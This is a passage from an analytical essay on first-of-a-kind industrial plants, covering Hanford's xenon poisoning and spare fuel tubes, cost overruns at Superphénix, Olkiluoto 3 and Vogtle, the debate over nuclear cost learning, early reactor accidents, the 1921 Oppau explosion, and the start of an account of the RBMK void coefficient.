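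Before the Hanford start-up, Babcock and Wheeler had visited Oak Ridge to ask whether the records showed a poison building up. The operators had not calibrated their rods well enough to tell, and hadn't thought it important. Babcock believed he had the authority to insist on a proper measurement, but decided not to because he had to go on working with these people. More than 40 years later he still didn't know whether that had been right. Leona Woods Marshall, a physicist at the Hanford start-up, recalled that X-10 had shown signs of irregular behaviour that a poison could have caused, although nobody could prove it.

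A careful test at constant temperature on the smaller reactor, X-10, would probably have revealed the problem. X-10 was big enough to show it, unlike the small trials that Merrow and colleagues distrusted. But its staff had other work to do, and the familiar effect of temperature hid the new one.

### The extra tubes

The physicists' design called for about 1,500 tubes. DuPont built 2,004, a third more, and used the extra tubes to fill out the corners of the block.

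Those involved credit different people for the spare capacity. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, names Hood Worthington, who led the design and added a third more capacity as normal chemical engineering practice. In *John Wheeler's Interview* (1965), Wheeler gives most of the credit to George Graves, Greenewalt's deputy, who kept a book of everything that might go wrong and checked every week what people were doing about it. Graves's colleagues wrote a poem in which he roars, "Dammit, give it stuff to spare, / The longhairs may have missed."

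Rohrbacher tells a story that Greenewalt asked General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who would get the blame if the plant failed, and Groves replied by asking how many more tubes Greenewalt wanted. The story may have been embellished over the years, but it fits DuPont's habits. In an oral history from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, another veteran recalled that if a client asked for a two-storey building, DuPont would put in enough steel for four. Some of the scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious.

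Babcock gives the fullest account of the reasons, and fission products play a surprisingly small part in it. He told DuPont's manufacturing managers that the design was losing k to one small change after another. The holes for instruments and safety rods had grown, and the tubes contained a bit more aluminium than planned. He compared extra fuel to money in the bank, to spend on whatever came up. The meeting took place on a Saturday afternoon, when the shield blocks that the tubes had to pass through were almost ready to leave the factory. Drilling more holes at Hanford would have been practically impossible. The change delayed the work by a week, and Babcock was unpopular with the manufacturing division for several weeks afterwards.

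*Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952), a Hanford technical report, gives the designers more credit. Its abstract states that they foresaw that some fission product might absorb neutrons strongly and provided extra k in case it did. This is probably a little generous, but it has some basis. Wheeler had written many memos on such poisons, and he and Babcock wrote the letter that asked for the change. But nobody could work out how many tubes a poison would require, because nobody knew how strong it would be.

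After the diagnosis, the physicists calculated how much power each load of fuel would allow, and the operators added fuel in stages to test the predictions.

| Date | Tubes with fuel | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1944 | 901 | 9 |
| 3 October | 1,003 | 10–15 |
| 30 November | 1,595 | about 125 |
| 15 January 1945 | 2,004 | 215 |
| 4 February | 2,004 | 250 |

The margin was barely enough. With fresh fuel in every tube, the reactor could reach about 220 megawatts. It reached 250 only after some of the new plutonium, which also splits, had raised k and neutrons had used up some of the impurities in the core that absorb them.

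Several people later said that the plant would have been useless without the extra tubes. Wheeler thought DuPont would have had to build a new reactor, too late for the war. Babcock disagreed. He guessed that 1,500 tubes would have given about 100 megawatts and was sure they would have given at least 50. The table supports his estimate, because the reactor ran at about 125 megawatts for most of December with 1,595 tubes. Without the extra tubes, the reactor would still have run, but it would have made less than half the intended plutonium, a serious setback in wartime.

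The B Reactor did very well by the standard RAND later used for process plants. In its seventh to twelfth months, it ran at or near its design power except for stops of less than a day to change fuel. The plants RAND studied averaged 72 percent of design capacity over the same months.

DuPont built two near-copies of the B Reactor, called D and F, at the same time. B took 19 weeks to go from first operation to full power. D took eight weeks and F took 12 days, partly because the operators now understood xenon and partly because the graphite and uranium were purer. But DuPont had designed all three before any had run, so a fault that the spare tubes could not fix would have disabled them all.

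### Judgement and luck

The B Reactor is a fairly good fit for Yudkowsky and Soares's exception for engineers with a strong predictive theory. The physicists were badly wrong about one number, but the theory it belonged to was sound. They already had a chart listing iodine-135 and xenon-135 with their half-lives, and once they knew which nucleus was responsible, they could calculate the remedy. The engineers at Columbus and Kemper had no comparable theory of wood dust or wet lignite and had to deal with the plants' faults one at a time.

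Sound theory would not have been enough without the spare tubes. The tubes worked because many different faults would have caused the same shortage of neutrons. Extra fuel could make up for xenon, thick aluminium or dirty graphite, so the engineers didn't have to guess which problem they would meet. The extra catalyst in Merrow's biofuels project did not protect against such a wide range of faults.

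The tubes would not have helped with every problem at Hanford either. Snell and Weinberg write that the difficulty of sealing the slugs in aluminium almost wrecked the project. If water had kept leaking into the slugs, room for thousands more of them would have been no use. The people making the fuel had to solve the sealing problem itself, and their practice on X-10's slugs helped.

It also mattered that xenon stopped the reactor. The staff could leave it alone, study the readings and try again the next day. Faults in some reactors raise the power instead, as at Chernobyl. The B Reactor had a weakness of this kind too, because its cooling water absorbed neutrons and losing the water would have increased k. The designers knew this and installed 29 safety rods that could drop into the core within two or three seconds. Xenon, however, was harmless because a fission product that absorbs neutrons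 can only slow the reaction, not because of anything the designers did.

DuPont deserves credit for including a margin, for Graves's book of possible crises, and for raising the power in steps with Wheeler and Fermi nearby. The size of the margin owed more to luck. Engineers chose a third out of habit and for other reasons, and that turned out to be almost exactly what was needed to overcome the xenon. A somewhat stronger poison would have kept the reactor well below its design power even with every tube full. The half-lives were also lucky, since a poison that lasted for months would not have cleared overnight and given Wheeler his clue.

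Snell and Weinberg think it was probably better that the designers didn't know about xenon. At the time, the project could hardly have tolerated losing another half percent or so of k. If someone had measured xenon's cross-section in early 1943, DuPont might well have given up on water cooling, or on graphite altogether, and lost months developing a reactor it did not need.

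## Superphénix, Olkiluoto 3 and Vogtle: first reactors of new designs

DuPont's engineers had almost nothing to copy when they built the B Reactor. Designers of later reactors had more experience to draw on, though how much depended on the design. Superphénix, a French reactor cooled by liquid sodium, used a technology that had run only in smaller plants. Olkiluoto 3, in Finland, was the first EPR to start construction. The EPR is a very large French and German design, but it cools its fuel with water, as most power reactors have done for decades. Vogtle 3 and 4, in Georgia, were the first AP1000s in the United States, but four were already running in China when Vogtle 3 started up.

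Novelty alone doesn't explain how these first attempts turned out. Superphénix, the most novel of the three designs, had the worst output, and Vogtle, the least novel, had the best, but their costs don't follow the same order.

| | Superphénix | Olkiluoto 3 | Vogtle 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early estimate or price | about 14 billion francs | €3 billion | about $14 billion |
| Actual cost | 26 billion francs | about €11 billion | about $35 billion |
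| Ratio | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Construction began | 1976 | 2005 | 2013 |
| In service | 1986 | 2023 | 2023 and 2024 |

The ratios are only a rough guide. The franc figures are in 1985 money, while the others include inflation, and the Finnish total adds the owner's investment to the builder's losses.

### Superphénix

A fast reactor works without slowing its neutrons down. Plutonium releases more neutrons when fast neutrons split it than when slow ones do, and the surplus can turn uranium-238 into more plutonium. A breeder is a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. In the 1970s French planners expected uranium to run short, and breeders offered a way to make the supply last far longer.

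Water would slow the neutrons, so designers cool these reactors with liquid sodium instead. Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010), in *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, a history of these reactors in six countries, explain that sodium works at low pressure, which makes a burst pipe less dangerous. But it burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only thin metal separates it from the water in the steam generators. Even a small repair can take months, because workers may first have to remove the fuel, drain the sodium and flush out the residue.

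France scaled up its fast breeder reactors in steps. Schneider (2009), in *Fast Breeder Reactors in France*, gives the peak heat output of the first experimental reactor, Rapsodie, as 40 megawatts. Its successor, Phénix, produced 563 megawatts of heat, and Superphénix was designed to produce about 3,000, or 1,200 megawatts of electricity. The last step was about a fivefold increase, compared with fiftyfold for KiOR's plant and well over a hundredfold for Kemper's gasifiers.

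However, the steps came close together. In April 1976, when Phénix had been supplying power for less than two and a half years, the government decided to build Superphénix. Phénix had its first serious sodium fire that July. It ran well for most of the 1980s, but in 1989 and 1990 its power dropped four times, each time falling by 28 to 45 percent within 50 milliseconds and then briefly rising above its original level. Investigators spent 200 person-years on the problem and never established the cause. They did discover that the same thing had happened in 1976 and 1978, when staff wrongly blamed slipping control rods. As with xenon at X-10, operators of the smaller reactor had explained away an early warning.

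The faults that stopped Superphénix were more mundane. In 1987 staff found sodium leaking from the tank that stored fuel on its way in and out of the reactor. The designers had chosen the wrong material, and nobody could repair the tank. Engineers took ten months to work out a new way of loading fuel, and approval took another 13. The original design gave the tank only one wall, and Schneider thinks the leak would probably have been much worse if the designers had not added a second.

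The builder had also lost people who knew the plant. Novatome, the engineering company, had dismissed 430 of its 750 employees at the end of 1985 because it could not send its bills until Superphénix entered commercial operation. When the tank leaked, the specialist who managed its database had gone, so getting access to the data took a while.

In 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the sodium, which took eight months to purify. That December the roof of the turbine hall collapsed under snow. In 1994 argon, the gas that covers the sodium, leaked from a heat exchanger and caused another long shutdown. Of these faults, only the tank was clearly a mistake in the reactor's design, and the roof would have been a problem at any power station.

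Defenders of Superphénix mostly blame its opponents. *Review and outlook*, in the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, attributes the long shutdowns mainly to a "legal guerrilla war" and calls 1996, the last year of operation, excellent. Their argument has some merit, because a court cancelled the reactor's restart licence in May 1991, just as the operator was getting ready to use it, and a new one wasn't issued until July 1994.

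But the legal stops can't account for most of the lost output. Superphénix generated 8.2 terawatt-hours in eleven years, less than 7 percent of what it could have made at full power. Excluding the three years of hearings and the 13 months of approvals after the tank leak raises the figure only to about 11 percent. This measure is a little harsh, since operators deliberately ran the reactor at low power for long periods, and each stop interrupted what they were learning. In 1996 it ran reliably, though at reduced power for much of the time, and produced about 31 percent of what it could have made in a year at full power.

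The government closed Superphénix in 1997, after an election that brought the Green Party into office. Replying to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, it said it had closed the reactor for economic reasons and that safety had played no part. Another reply there described Superphénix as a considerable technological leap that had been hard to master and had cost much more than planned. Its operator expected a total cost of 65 billion francs, including fuel, operation and dismantling.

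By then the reason for building it had also disappeared. Uranium fell from $40 to $15 a pound between the mid-1970s and the reactor's start-up. In 1976 the head of France's atomic energy commission forecast 540 commercial breeders worldwide by 2000, but in 2000 none the size of Superphénix was running. Even if it had worked perfectly, Superphénix would have struggled to pay for itself, because by the commission's own figures it cost 2.58 times as much per kilowatt to build as a water-cooled reactor.

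### Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3 was a much easier technical task, and its builders still finished it fourteen years late. The French company Areva and Siemens agreed to build the 1,600-megawatt reactor for a fixed price of €3 billion and finish it in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *Dates revised again for Olkiluoto 3*. Construction began in August 2005. The reactor first sent power to the grid in March 2022 and entered commercial operation in May 2023. Its owner, the Finnish utility TVO, had invested about €5.5 billion by the time it settled its legal disputes with the builders in 2018, and Areva had lost about the same amount.

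*STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023) lists the main difficulties seen by Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, as the first use of the design, the long gap since Europe had last built a reactor, and a schedule that was too ambitious for a plant larger than any before it. Engineers had also not completed enough of the design. Areva did not realise how much was missing, and it took about two years before construction proceeded in a controlled way. Merrow and colleagues had measured the same weakness, incomplete design, with their definition index in 1981.

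In the talk *Lessons for the next NPP [nuclear power plant] projects*, STUK's director general emphasizes the loss of experience (Laaksonen, 2011). Many of the people who had designed the existing reactors had retired, and without orders no company could afford to keep a large design staff. A supplier could recruit and train enough designers only after signing a contract, so they learned the job during the project. Many experienced subcontractors had also left the business, so Areva had to find new ones and teach them nuclear standards. Areva had supplied reactors before but had never managed the construction of a whole plant.

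| Source of trouble | What went wrong at Olkiluoto 3 |
|---|---|
| Design | Detailed plans were incomplete in 2005, and the control system's design was still unfinished in 2014 |
| Construction | The foundation concrete was irregular, and welders on the containment lacked proper instructions |
| Supply | Heavy forgings fell short of the standard, and manufacturers had to remake some large parts once or twice |
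| Licensing | Areva was not used to a regulator that had to approve manufacturing plans before work on key parts could start |

Licensing delays are hard to separate from other delays. When an inspector rejects a forging, the project loses time because of a defect in the forging. Finding the defect after start-up would be far more expensive and possibly dangerous.

Siemens installed the main turbine equipment only about a year behind schedule. It worked on the same site for the same customer, so Finnish conditions can't fully explain the plant's delay. The turbine side used more familiar technology and faced less demanding nuclear rules, but we can't tell from this comparison which helped more.

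Some faults appeared only when the plant ran. In May 2022 workers found that pieces of metal had come loose in a steam reheater, and the repair took about three months. That October they found cracks in the impellers of all four feedwater pumps, which return water to the steam generators, and TVO fitted sturdier impellers. Like the cooler tubes at Kemper, the pumps were ordinary equipment that engineers had made larger than at other plants, and nobody found the weakness until the pumps had run at full scale.

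Since then the reactor has worked reasonably well. World Nuclear News' *TVO completes Final Takeover of Olkiluoto 3* reports that the owner, TVO, accepted it in 2025 after two years of what it called reliable operation. TVO's *Olkiluoto produced about a quarter of Finnish electricity in 2025* reports that the reactor produced 10.38 terawatt-hours that year, with no unplanned interruptions. It was available 82.6 percent of the time, its best result so far.

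*Production in 2025*, from TVO shareholder Pohjolan Voima, gives a lower figure of 75.5 percent, up from 70.4 percent in 2024. This is the electricity the reactor made as a share of what it could have made at full power. The two figures differ because an available reactor may still run below full power. Pohjolan Voima explains that Olkiluoto 3 is so large that a sudden stop could upset the Finnish grid. It can therefore run at full capacity only with a system that would immediately cut consumption or raise production elsewhere if it stopped. Low electricity prices also give the owner a reason to reduce output at times. RAND would not have counted output lost to weak demand against the plant, so by its standard Olkiluoto 3 was between 75 and 83 percent in its second full calendar year, close to the 85 percent that Merrow and colleagues called good.

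### Vogtle 3 and 4

The AP1000 is also a water-cooled reactor, with an output of about 1,100 megawatts. The American company Westinghouse simplified its safety systems so that gravity and natural circulation could cool the fuel in an emergency, with fewer pumps and valves. Westinghouse also expected to save time by having factories make large sections that workers would join on site.

Around 2000, vendors and supporters of nuclear power predicted that advanced reactors such as Vogtle's would cost slightly over $1,000 per kilowatt. Kubic shows how the estimates rose once American utilities had to consider signing contracts, partly because the early figures left out land, cooling towers and interest. Vogtle ultimately cost about $35 billion for some 2,200 megawatts, or roughly $16,000 per kilowatt. General inflation alone would have less than doubled the original figure.

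The utilities' estimate was far more accurate than the vendors' but still much too low. In 2009 the utilities expected to pay about $14 billion and to have the reactors running in 2016 and 2017. Vogtle 3 entered commercial operation in July 2023 and Vogtle 4 in April 2024, each about seven years late.

Most of the known faults at Vogtle were in construction and supply. A factory in Louisiana delivered sections late and with defects. New construction methods carry their own risk, and in Merrow's study of megaprojects, new materials or construction methods were associated with average cost growth of 59 percent, more than first-of-a-kind technology was. In 2021 inspectors found that workers had run safety-related cables too close together, and crews had to redo many of them. During the start-up of Vogtle 3, a pipe vibrated and was found to lack supports shown on the drawings. Later in 2023 a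 faulty coolant pump delayed Vogtle 4.

Vogtle had overruns even though licensing should have been less of a problem than for earlier American reactors. The regulator had certified the AP1000 design in advance and gave the owners one licence to both build and operate each reactor. Kubic expected this process to keep cost increases modest, though he pointed out in 2014 that nobody had fully tried it. A detailed licence can make small changes slow, because a builder who departs from the approved design may need permission before continuing. In 2012 the project lost months because steel bars in the foundation did not match the approved design.

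Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, largely because of its losses on American AP1000s. Vogtle's owners decided to continue, but the owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two more AP1000s that July after spending about $9 billion. Counting only finished American AP1000s therefore leaves out half of those started, and RAND's sample has the same gap.

Once running, the two Vogtle reactors have generally stayed close to full power between refuelling stops, the best operating record of the three projects. This fits the RAND finding that plants with few new steps tend to run well. It also fits the finding that cost and output have different causes. Superphénix used the most new technology but had the lowest ratio of actual to expected cost, while Olkiluoto 3 had mature technology, an unfinished design and inexperienced builders.

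### Whether later units did better

Vogtle 4 is a weak test of learning from a finished plant, because its construction began only eight months after Vogtle 3's. Both took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. The clearest improvement was in the time from first chain reaction to commercial operation, which fell from 147 days at Vogtle 3 to 75 at Vogtle 4. Similarly, Hanford's D and F reactors reached full power much faster than its B reactor.

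The EPRs give a longer series.

| Reactor | Construction began | In service | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 2023 | 18 |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 2024 (first power to grid) | 17 |
| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 2018 | 9 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | 2019 | 9 |
| Hinkley Point C, England | 2017 | 2030 (expected) | 13 |

The Chinese reactors took half as long as the European ones, and Taishan 1 became the first EPR to run although it was the third to start construction. China had been building reactors continuously and still had the designers, welders and suppliers that Laaksonen found missing in Europe. This is a more likely explanation than lessons from Finland, since the builders at Flamanville could also avoid some of the Finnish mistakes and did hardly any better than those at Olkiluoto. The AP1000s support this explanation less strongly, since the first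 Chinese unit took about nine years. The explanation also matches Merrow's finding that proven technology still raises overruns when it is new to the company using it.

Operators shut Taishan's first reactor for about a year from July 2021 because some of its fuel rods had leaked.

None of these EPRs meets Merrow and colleagues' conditions for a follow-on plant. Work on all of them began before any EPR had produced power, so their designers could learn from the other plants' construction but not from their operation.

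### The dispute over learning

A reactor can exceed its budget and still be cheaper than the one before, so overruns don't settle whether costs fall with experience. Economists have argued about this for years. (The overruns are large in any case. Kubic reports that the six nuclear plants among Merrow's megaprojects cost 2.57 times their estimates on average, the worst of any group.)

Kubic collected figures for 97 American reactors and found that the cost per unit of power rose about 17 percent a year, when inflation averaged about 5 percent. After he adjusted for size, construction time and interest rates, costs still rose more than 10 percent a year faster than inflation between 1965 and 1989. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not visibly change the trend. Kubic blames steadily growing regulation, and mentions an engineering code for nuclear parts that expanded from one volume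 in 1963 to 12. That explanation is plausible, but his model does not test it, because it measures only how fast costs rose.

In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler found that real costs per kilowatt more than tripled between France's early reactors and its last ones. This happened even though conditions in France seemed to favour learning, with one utility, one main reactor builder and a few standard designs. He called the increase "negative learning" and thought that larger and more complicated designs had cancelled out the benefits of experience.

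Grubler had to reconstruct the cost of individual reactors from the utility's yearly spending. In 2012 France's Court of Auditors published figures from the utility's accounts that showed a smaller increase. In 2010 money, the first pair of water-cooled reactors in the series cost about €1.1 million per megawatt, and the last two pairs cost about €2.1 million and €1.4 million. The correction weakens Grubler's result but doesn't reverse it, because costs still rose.

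Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus widened the comparison to 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. They found that costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more mildly in several other countries, and fell in South Korea. They concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

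Two groups of critics, one including Grubler, replied in the same journal the following year. They objected that overnight cost excludes the interest that builds up during delays, which can be a large part of the total cost. They also distrusted the South Korean figures, which came from the industry and which no outsider had audited. They argued that small demonstration reactors, which are always expensive for their size, made early costs seem to fall faster than they did for commercial plants. Lovering and her co-authors answered that interest rates differ so much between countries and decades that including them would obscure how construction costs themselves had changed.

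The critics are right to count interest when the question is whether to order a reactor, because the owner has to pay it. Overnight cost is more useful for finding out whether builders get better with practice. South Korea's record remains the best evidence that they can, but it is also the least checked. Its companies built similar reactors one after another without long gaps, which is close to what Merrow and colleagues recommended for process plants. France did much of this too, but kept changing the design. Experience seems to help when the same people build nearly the same thing again, and countries have rarely managed that for long.

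### Accidents in early reactors

There seems to be no published count of first units by reactor type that records both lifetime output and serious accidents. Such a count would be the closest nuclear equivalent to the RAND study.

The history by Cochran and colleagues lists 17 major fast reactors that had operated by 2010, from tiny experiments to Superphénix. In two of them, both American and among the earliest, some of the fuel melted. The list mixes first units with successors and is too short to give a reliable accident rate.

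EBR-I in Idaho was the first reactor to generate electricity and to demonstrate breeding. Once its power started to rise, it tended to rise further. In November 1955, during an experiment to understand this instability, 40 to 50 percent of the core melted. Researchers removed the damaged core, repaired the reactor and used it until 1963.

Fermi 1, near Detroit, was the largest fast reactor of its time. In October 1966 a zirconium plate came loose and blocked the flow of sodium to part of the core, and two of the 105 fuel assemblies melted. The builders had added the plate late as a safety feature, to protect the bottom of the vessel if fuel ever melted. Nobody detected contamination outside the containment. Repairs took about four years. In 1971 the reactor made only 3.4 percent of the electricity it could have, and it closed the next year.

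Other reactor types also had accidents. At Lucens, an experimental Swiss reactor in an underground cavern, moisture corroded the metal around the fuel during a shutdown. When operators restarted the reactor in January 1969, corrosion products blocked the coolant flow, and a fuel element melted and burst its pressure tube. The cavern held most of the radioactive material and nobody was hurt, but the reactor never ran again. The worst such accident in the United States happened in 1961 at SL-1, a small army prototype in Idaho. It killed three men after one of them pulled the central control rod too far out by hand.

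Size and location limited the damage in most of these cases. EBR-I and SL-1 stood in the Idaho desert because officials wanted reactor experiments far from cities. A reactor could still be dangerous after it shut down. According to Schneider, an engineer died at Rapsodie in 1994, eleven years after it closed, when a tank exploded while workers were cleaning out the last of the sodium.

Cochran and colleagues give the lifetime output of four fast reactors as a share of their potential: 6.6 percent for Superphénix, 21 percent for Britain's PFR, 34 percent for Phénix and 72 percent for Russia's BN-600. The BN-600 figure shows that sodium cooling doesn't rule out steady operation. BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, and 14 of them caused fires. But its designers knew about a huge fire at the previous Russian reactor, BN-350, so they put each steam generator in its own bunker and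 included a spare, so that the reactor could keep running while workers repaired a damaged one. Spare capacity had also helped at Hanford, although the designers there didn't know which fault they were preparing for.

### First units in 2025 and 2026

Most recent first units have also started late. India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor is probably the most extreme case. In 1990 its developers expected it to start by 2000, and when construction began in 2004 they aimed for 2010. At the end of 2025 it had still not sustained a chain reaction.

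Among the EPRs, Flamanville 3 reached full power only in December 2025, a year after it joined the grid. The expected cost of Hinkley Point C has risen to £35 billion in 2015 prices, from £18 billion when the British government approved it in 2016. Pohjolan Voima (2026), one of Olkiluoto 3's owners, reported that its electricity generation rose from 6.4 to 8.6 terawatt-hours in the first half of the year, mainly because the reactor's annual outage had moved to the autumn.

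Developers of small reactors hope to avoid these problems by building many identical units, each cheap enough to be a tolerable risk. In May 2025, Ontario approved one of the first in a Western country, a 300-megawatt BWRX-300 at Darlington. It is a smaller and simpler version of a long-established water-cooled type, with much less new technology than Superphénix had. Ontario expects to finish the first unit in 2030 and has budgeted C$6.1 billion for it, plus C$1.6 billion for facilities that all four planned units will share. The budget for the whole project is C$20.9 billion, so Ontario is counting on the other three units to cost an average of C$4.4 billion each, more than a quarter less than the first.

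## Oppau and Chernobyl: disasters after the first units had worked

A plant can start well and still go badly wrong years later. BASF's works at Oppau, in Germany, was the first commercial plant to make ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process. It opened successfully in 1913, but in 1921 one of its storage buildings exploded and killed more than 500 people. The first RBMK, a Soviet type of power reactor, started up in 1973, and a later one exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. People at both sites had years of operating experience, but it failed to protect them, for different reasons.

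### How BASF solved the reactor problem

The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air. The chemist Fritz Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol showed BASF a tabletop version in July 1909. The plant at Oppau would run the reaction at about 200 times atmospheric pressure and 600 °C. Under these conditions, hydrogen removes carbon from ordinary steel and makes the steel brittle.

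BASF's Carl Bosch solved the problem in 1911 with a double-walled reaction vessel. An inner tube of soft iron, which has little carbon to lose, held the hot gas, and a steel shell around it withstood the pressure. His colleague Alwin Mittasch developed an iron catalyst to replace Haber's expensive osmium.

*A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster* (Kristensen, 2016), a report from Norway's defence research institute, gives BASF's ammonia output at each stage. The test site at Ludwigshafen had made about 5 kilograms in total by July 1910. It averaged 30 kilograms a day in 1911 and reached 1,000 kilograms a day in February 1912. Construction at Oppau began that May, and by late October 1913 the plant was making 10 tonnes a day. This was only ten times the test site's February 1912 output, and BASF had dealt with the problems with the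 vessel and the catalyst before it started to build.

The explosion came from a solid fertiliser that BASF began making at Oppau in 1919. The ammonia equipment did not cause the disaster, and most of it survived.

### Blasting the fertiliser loose

During the First World War, Oppau made nitrates for munitions, and afterwards BASF wanted to sell ammonium nitrate to farmers. Ammonium nitrate absorbs water from the air, sets hard in storage and can explode, so BASF mixed it with an equal weight of ammonium sulphate, which does not explode. The mixture still set so hard that a contractor's workers had to break it up with explosives.

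BASF's chemists had checked whether this was safe. They put 10 grams of each mixture into a hole in a lead block, set off a detonator and measured how much the hole grew.

| Ammonium nitrate in the mixture | Growth of the hole (cubic centimetres) |
|---|---|
| 50% (the factory's product) | 3 |
| 55% | 5–11 |
| 60% | 35–39 |
| 75% | 126–129 |
| 100% | 150–156 |

TNT gives about 300. The chemists concluded that the fertiliser had little or no explosive power if it contained less than about 60 percent ammonium nitrate, and BASF chose 50 percent partly to leave a margin. Kristensen finds it hard to understand how anyone could approve blasting a material that a modest surplus of ammonium nitrate would have made explosive.

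The test also used very little fertiliser. A detonation dies out if the charge is too narrow, and for ammonium nitrate materials the minimum width can be 10 centimetres or more. The hole in the lead block was 2.5 centimetres wide. The lead confined the charge, which helps sustain a detonation, so it is hard to say how much the width mattered. BASF apparently never tested this fertiliser in larger amounts.

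Experience then seemed to confirm the result. The factory's managers estimated that workers had fired 20,000 to 30,000 shots without harm, including one blast of 150 cartridges.

### The change in drying

Until the end of 1920, BASF cooled the hot, wet mixture in a channel with turning screws, where it hardened into lumps. Early in 1921, according to BASF, it began spraying the mixture through nozzles with compressed air, which made a fine, dry powder that farmers could spread more easily. From 27 April, workers sprayed the mixture straight into silo 110, a storage building.

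At first they moved the nozzle around, which left overlapping heaps with about 4 percent moisture. From the end of May they kept it in one place, pointed at openings above a conveyor belt. Some of the powder missed the openings and built up around them, and finer dust settled over the rest of the silo. The summer was exceptionally hot and dry, and this material held only about 2 percent moisture. BASF measured the moisture but not the nitrogen content, which would have shown any surplus of ammonium nitrate.

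Workers fired 100 to 120 shots in silo 110 in May and June, all in fertiliser from the earlier heaps. They started blasting the newer material on 20 September, probably with 13 shots. At 7:32 the next morning the silo exploded, most likely at the first shot of the day. A larger explosion followed four seconds later. Kristensen thinks the first explosion loosened more of the fertiliser and another charge then went off in it.

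The official German inquiry counted 559 people dead or missing and 1,977 injured. In the town of Oppau, 1,036 buildings collapsed. The crater was 165 metres long, although only about a tenth of the 4,500 tonnes of fertiliser in the silo had exploded. The next silo held at least 7,000 tonnes of the same fertiliser, and none of it exploded, even when the blast threw a railway wagon into the building.

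The thousands of safe shots were much weaker evidence than they looked, because few of them were in the new material. If every shot in a given material carries the same risk, independently of the others, then n safe shots in a row rule out, with 95 percent confidence, a risk per shot above 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Material | Safe shots | Highest risk per shot not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| All fertiliser blasted at Oppau | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
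| Fertiliser sprayed into silo 110 | about 120 | 1 in 40 |
| Fertiliser sprayed there after May 1921 | 13 | 1 in 5 |

If each shot had a one in ten chance of setting off the newest material, workers still had about a one in four chance of firing the first 13 shots without detonating it.

### What remains uncertain about Oppau

Investigators could test only the fertiliser that had not exploded. British specialists tried charges of up to about 110 kilograms and could not make them detonate. They had received hard, compacted samples and pressed some even tighter, mistakenly believing that this would make them easier to detonate. Loose material detonates more easily because a shock heats its tiny pockets of air, and the explosion starts from these hot spots. Physicists did not work this out until the 1940s.

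The German investigators came closer, getting a more or less complete explosion from a loosely packed half-and-half mixture. But they had mixed the two salts dry, while the factory combined them in hot liquid, and the two products behave slightly differently.

The spraying may also have separated the salts. Dust from another building where BASF had sprayed the mixture contained up to 75 percent ammonium nitrate, well into the explosive range. A Bavarian commission suspected that the same thing had happened in silo 110. The national parliament's experts disagreed, because the other building was hotter and better ventilated.

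The parliamentary committee decided that it could not reliably determine the cause, according to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*. In his final report of 1925–26, Hermann Kast, the chemist at the centre of the technical inquiry, blamed the physical changes from spray-drying. BASF now says the significant elements are known. Kristensen thinks the looseness of the powder was perhaps the most important cause, but that a surplus of ammonium nitrate may have been decisive and that the question may never be settled. Either way, the danger came from the new drying method, which BASF had treated as an improvement to the same product.

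Kast and his colleagues wrote that even experts did not generally know that the physical form of a substance could affect how easily it exploded. BASF probably would not have discovered the danger by repeating the lead-block test before the disaster, since investigators who repeated it afterward got much the same results as BASF.

A possible warning came two months earlier, on 26 July 1921, when workers at Kriewald, in Upper Silesia, used explosives to loosen caked ammonium nitrate in a railway wagon and caused an explosion that killed 19 people. BASF apparently heard about it only after its own disaster. Hearing sooner might not have changed much, because the wagon held pure ammonium nitrate, which BASF's chemists already knew could explode.

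The German authorities banned blasting in fertiliser. BASF's *1921 / Explosion in Oppau* reports that the company stopped making the fertiliser that had exploded and resumed only in 1940, with a modified process.

### How an RBMK could gain power as its water boiled

Engineers knew far more about the RBMK's faults before the Chernobyl accident. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by the International Atomic Energy Agency's panel of safety advisers (INSAG). The volume also contains a 1991 report by a Soviet commission that compared the reactor's design with Soviet safety rules.

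Like the reactors at Hanford, the RBMK used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool its fuel. In the RBMK, the water boiled as it passed the fuel. Water absorbs some neutrons, but steam is so thin that it absorbs very few. When more of the water turned to steam, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and the rising power boiled still more water. Most power reactors don't have this problem because they also use water to slow the neutrons, so losing it weakens the reaction.

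Engineers call a bubble of steam a void, and the change in the reaction as voids increase is the void coefficient. In an RBMK with a normal mix of new and used fuel, losing all the water would have raised k, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the last, by 2 to 2.5 percent, which is a very large increase. About half a percent of the neutrons in such a reactor emerge late, some of them many seconds after a nucleus splits, which gives operators time to respond. If k exceeds 1 by more than that half percent, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power may multiply many times within a second.

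The reactor's first months of operation did not reveal this, because the design was safer then than it was later. Operators loaded a new RBMK with fresh fuel and about 200 extra absorbers, which made the void coefficient slightly negative. As the fuel burned up, they removed absorbers to get more energy out of it. In measurements at Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK, the effect of losing the water on reactivity changed from slightly negative to positive, at about five times the delayed neutron fraction.

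A calculation in the design documents wrongly showed that losing the water would raise k at first and then lower it, shutting the reactor down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed a large rise instead. The Soviet commission found that designers, operators and regulators had all given too little weight to the measurements and had never properly explained why these differed from the design.

### Why the control rods could add power

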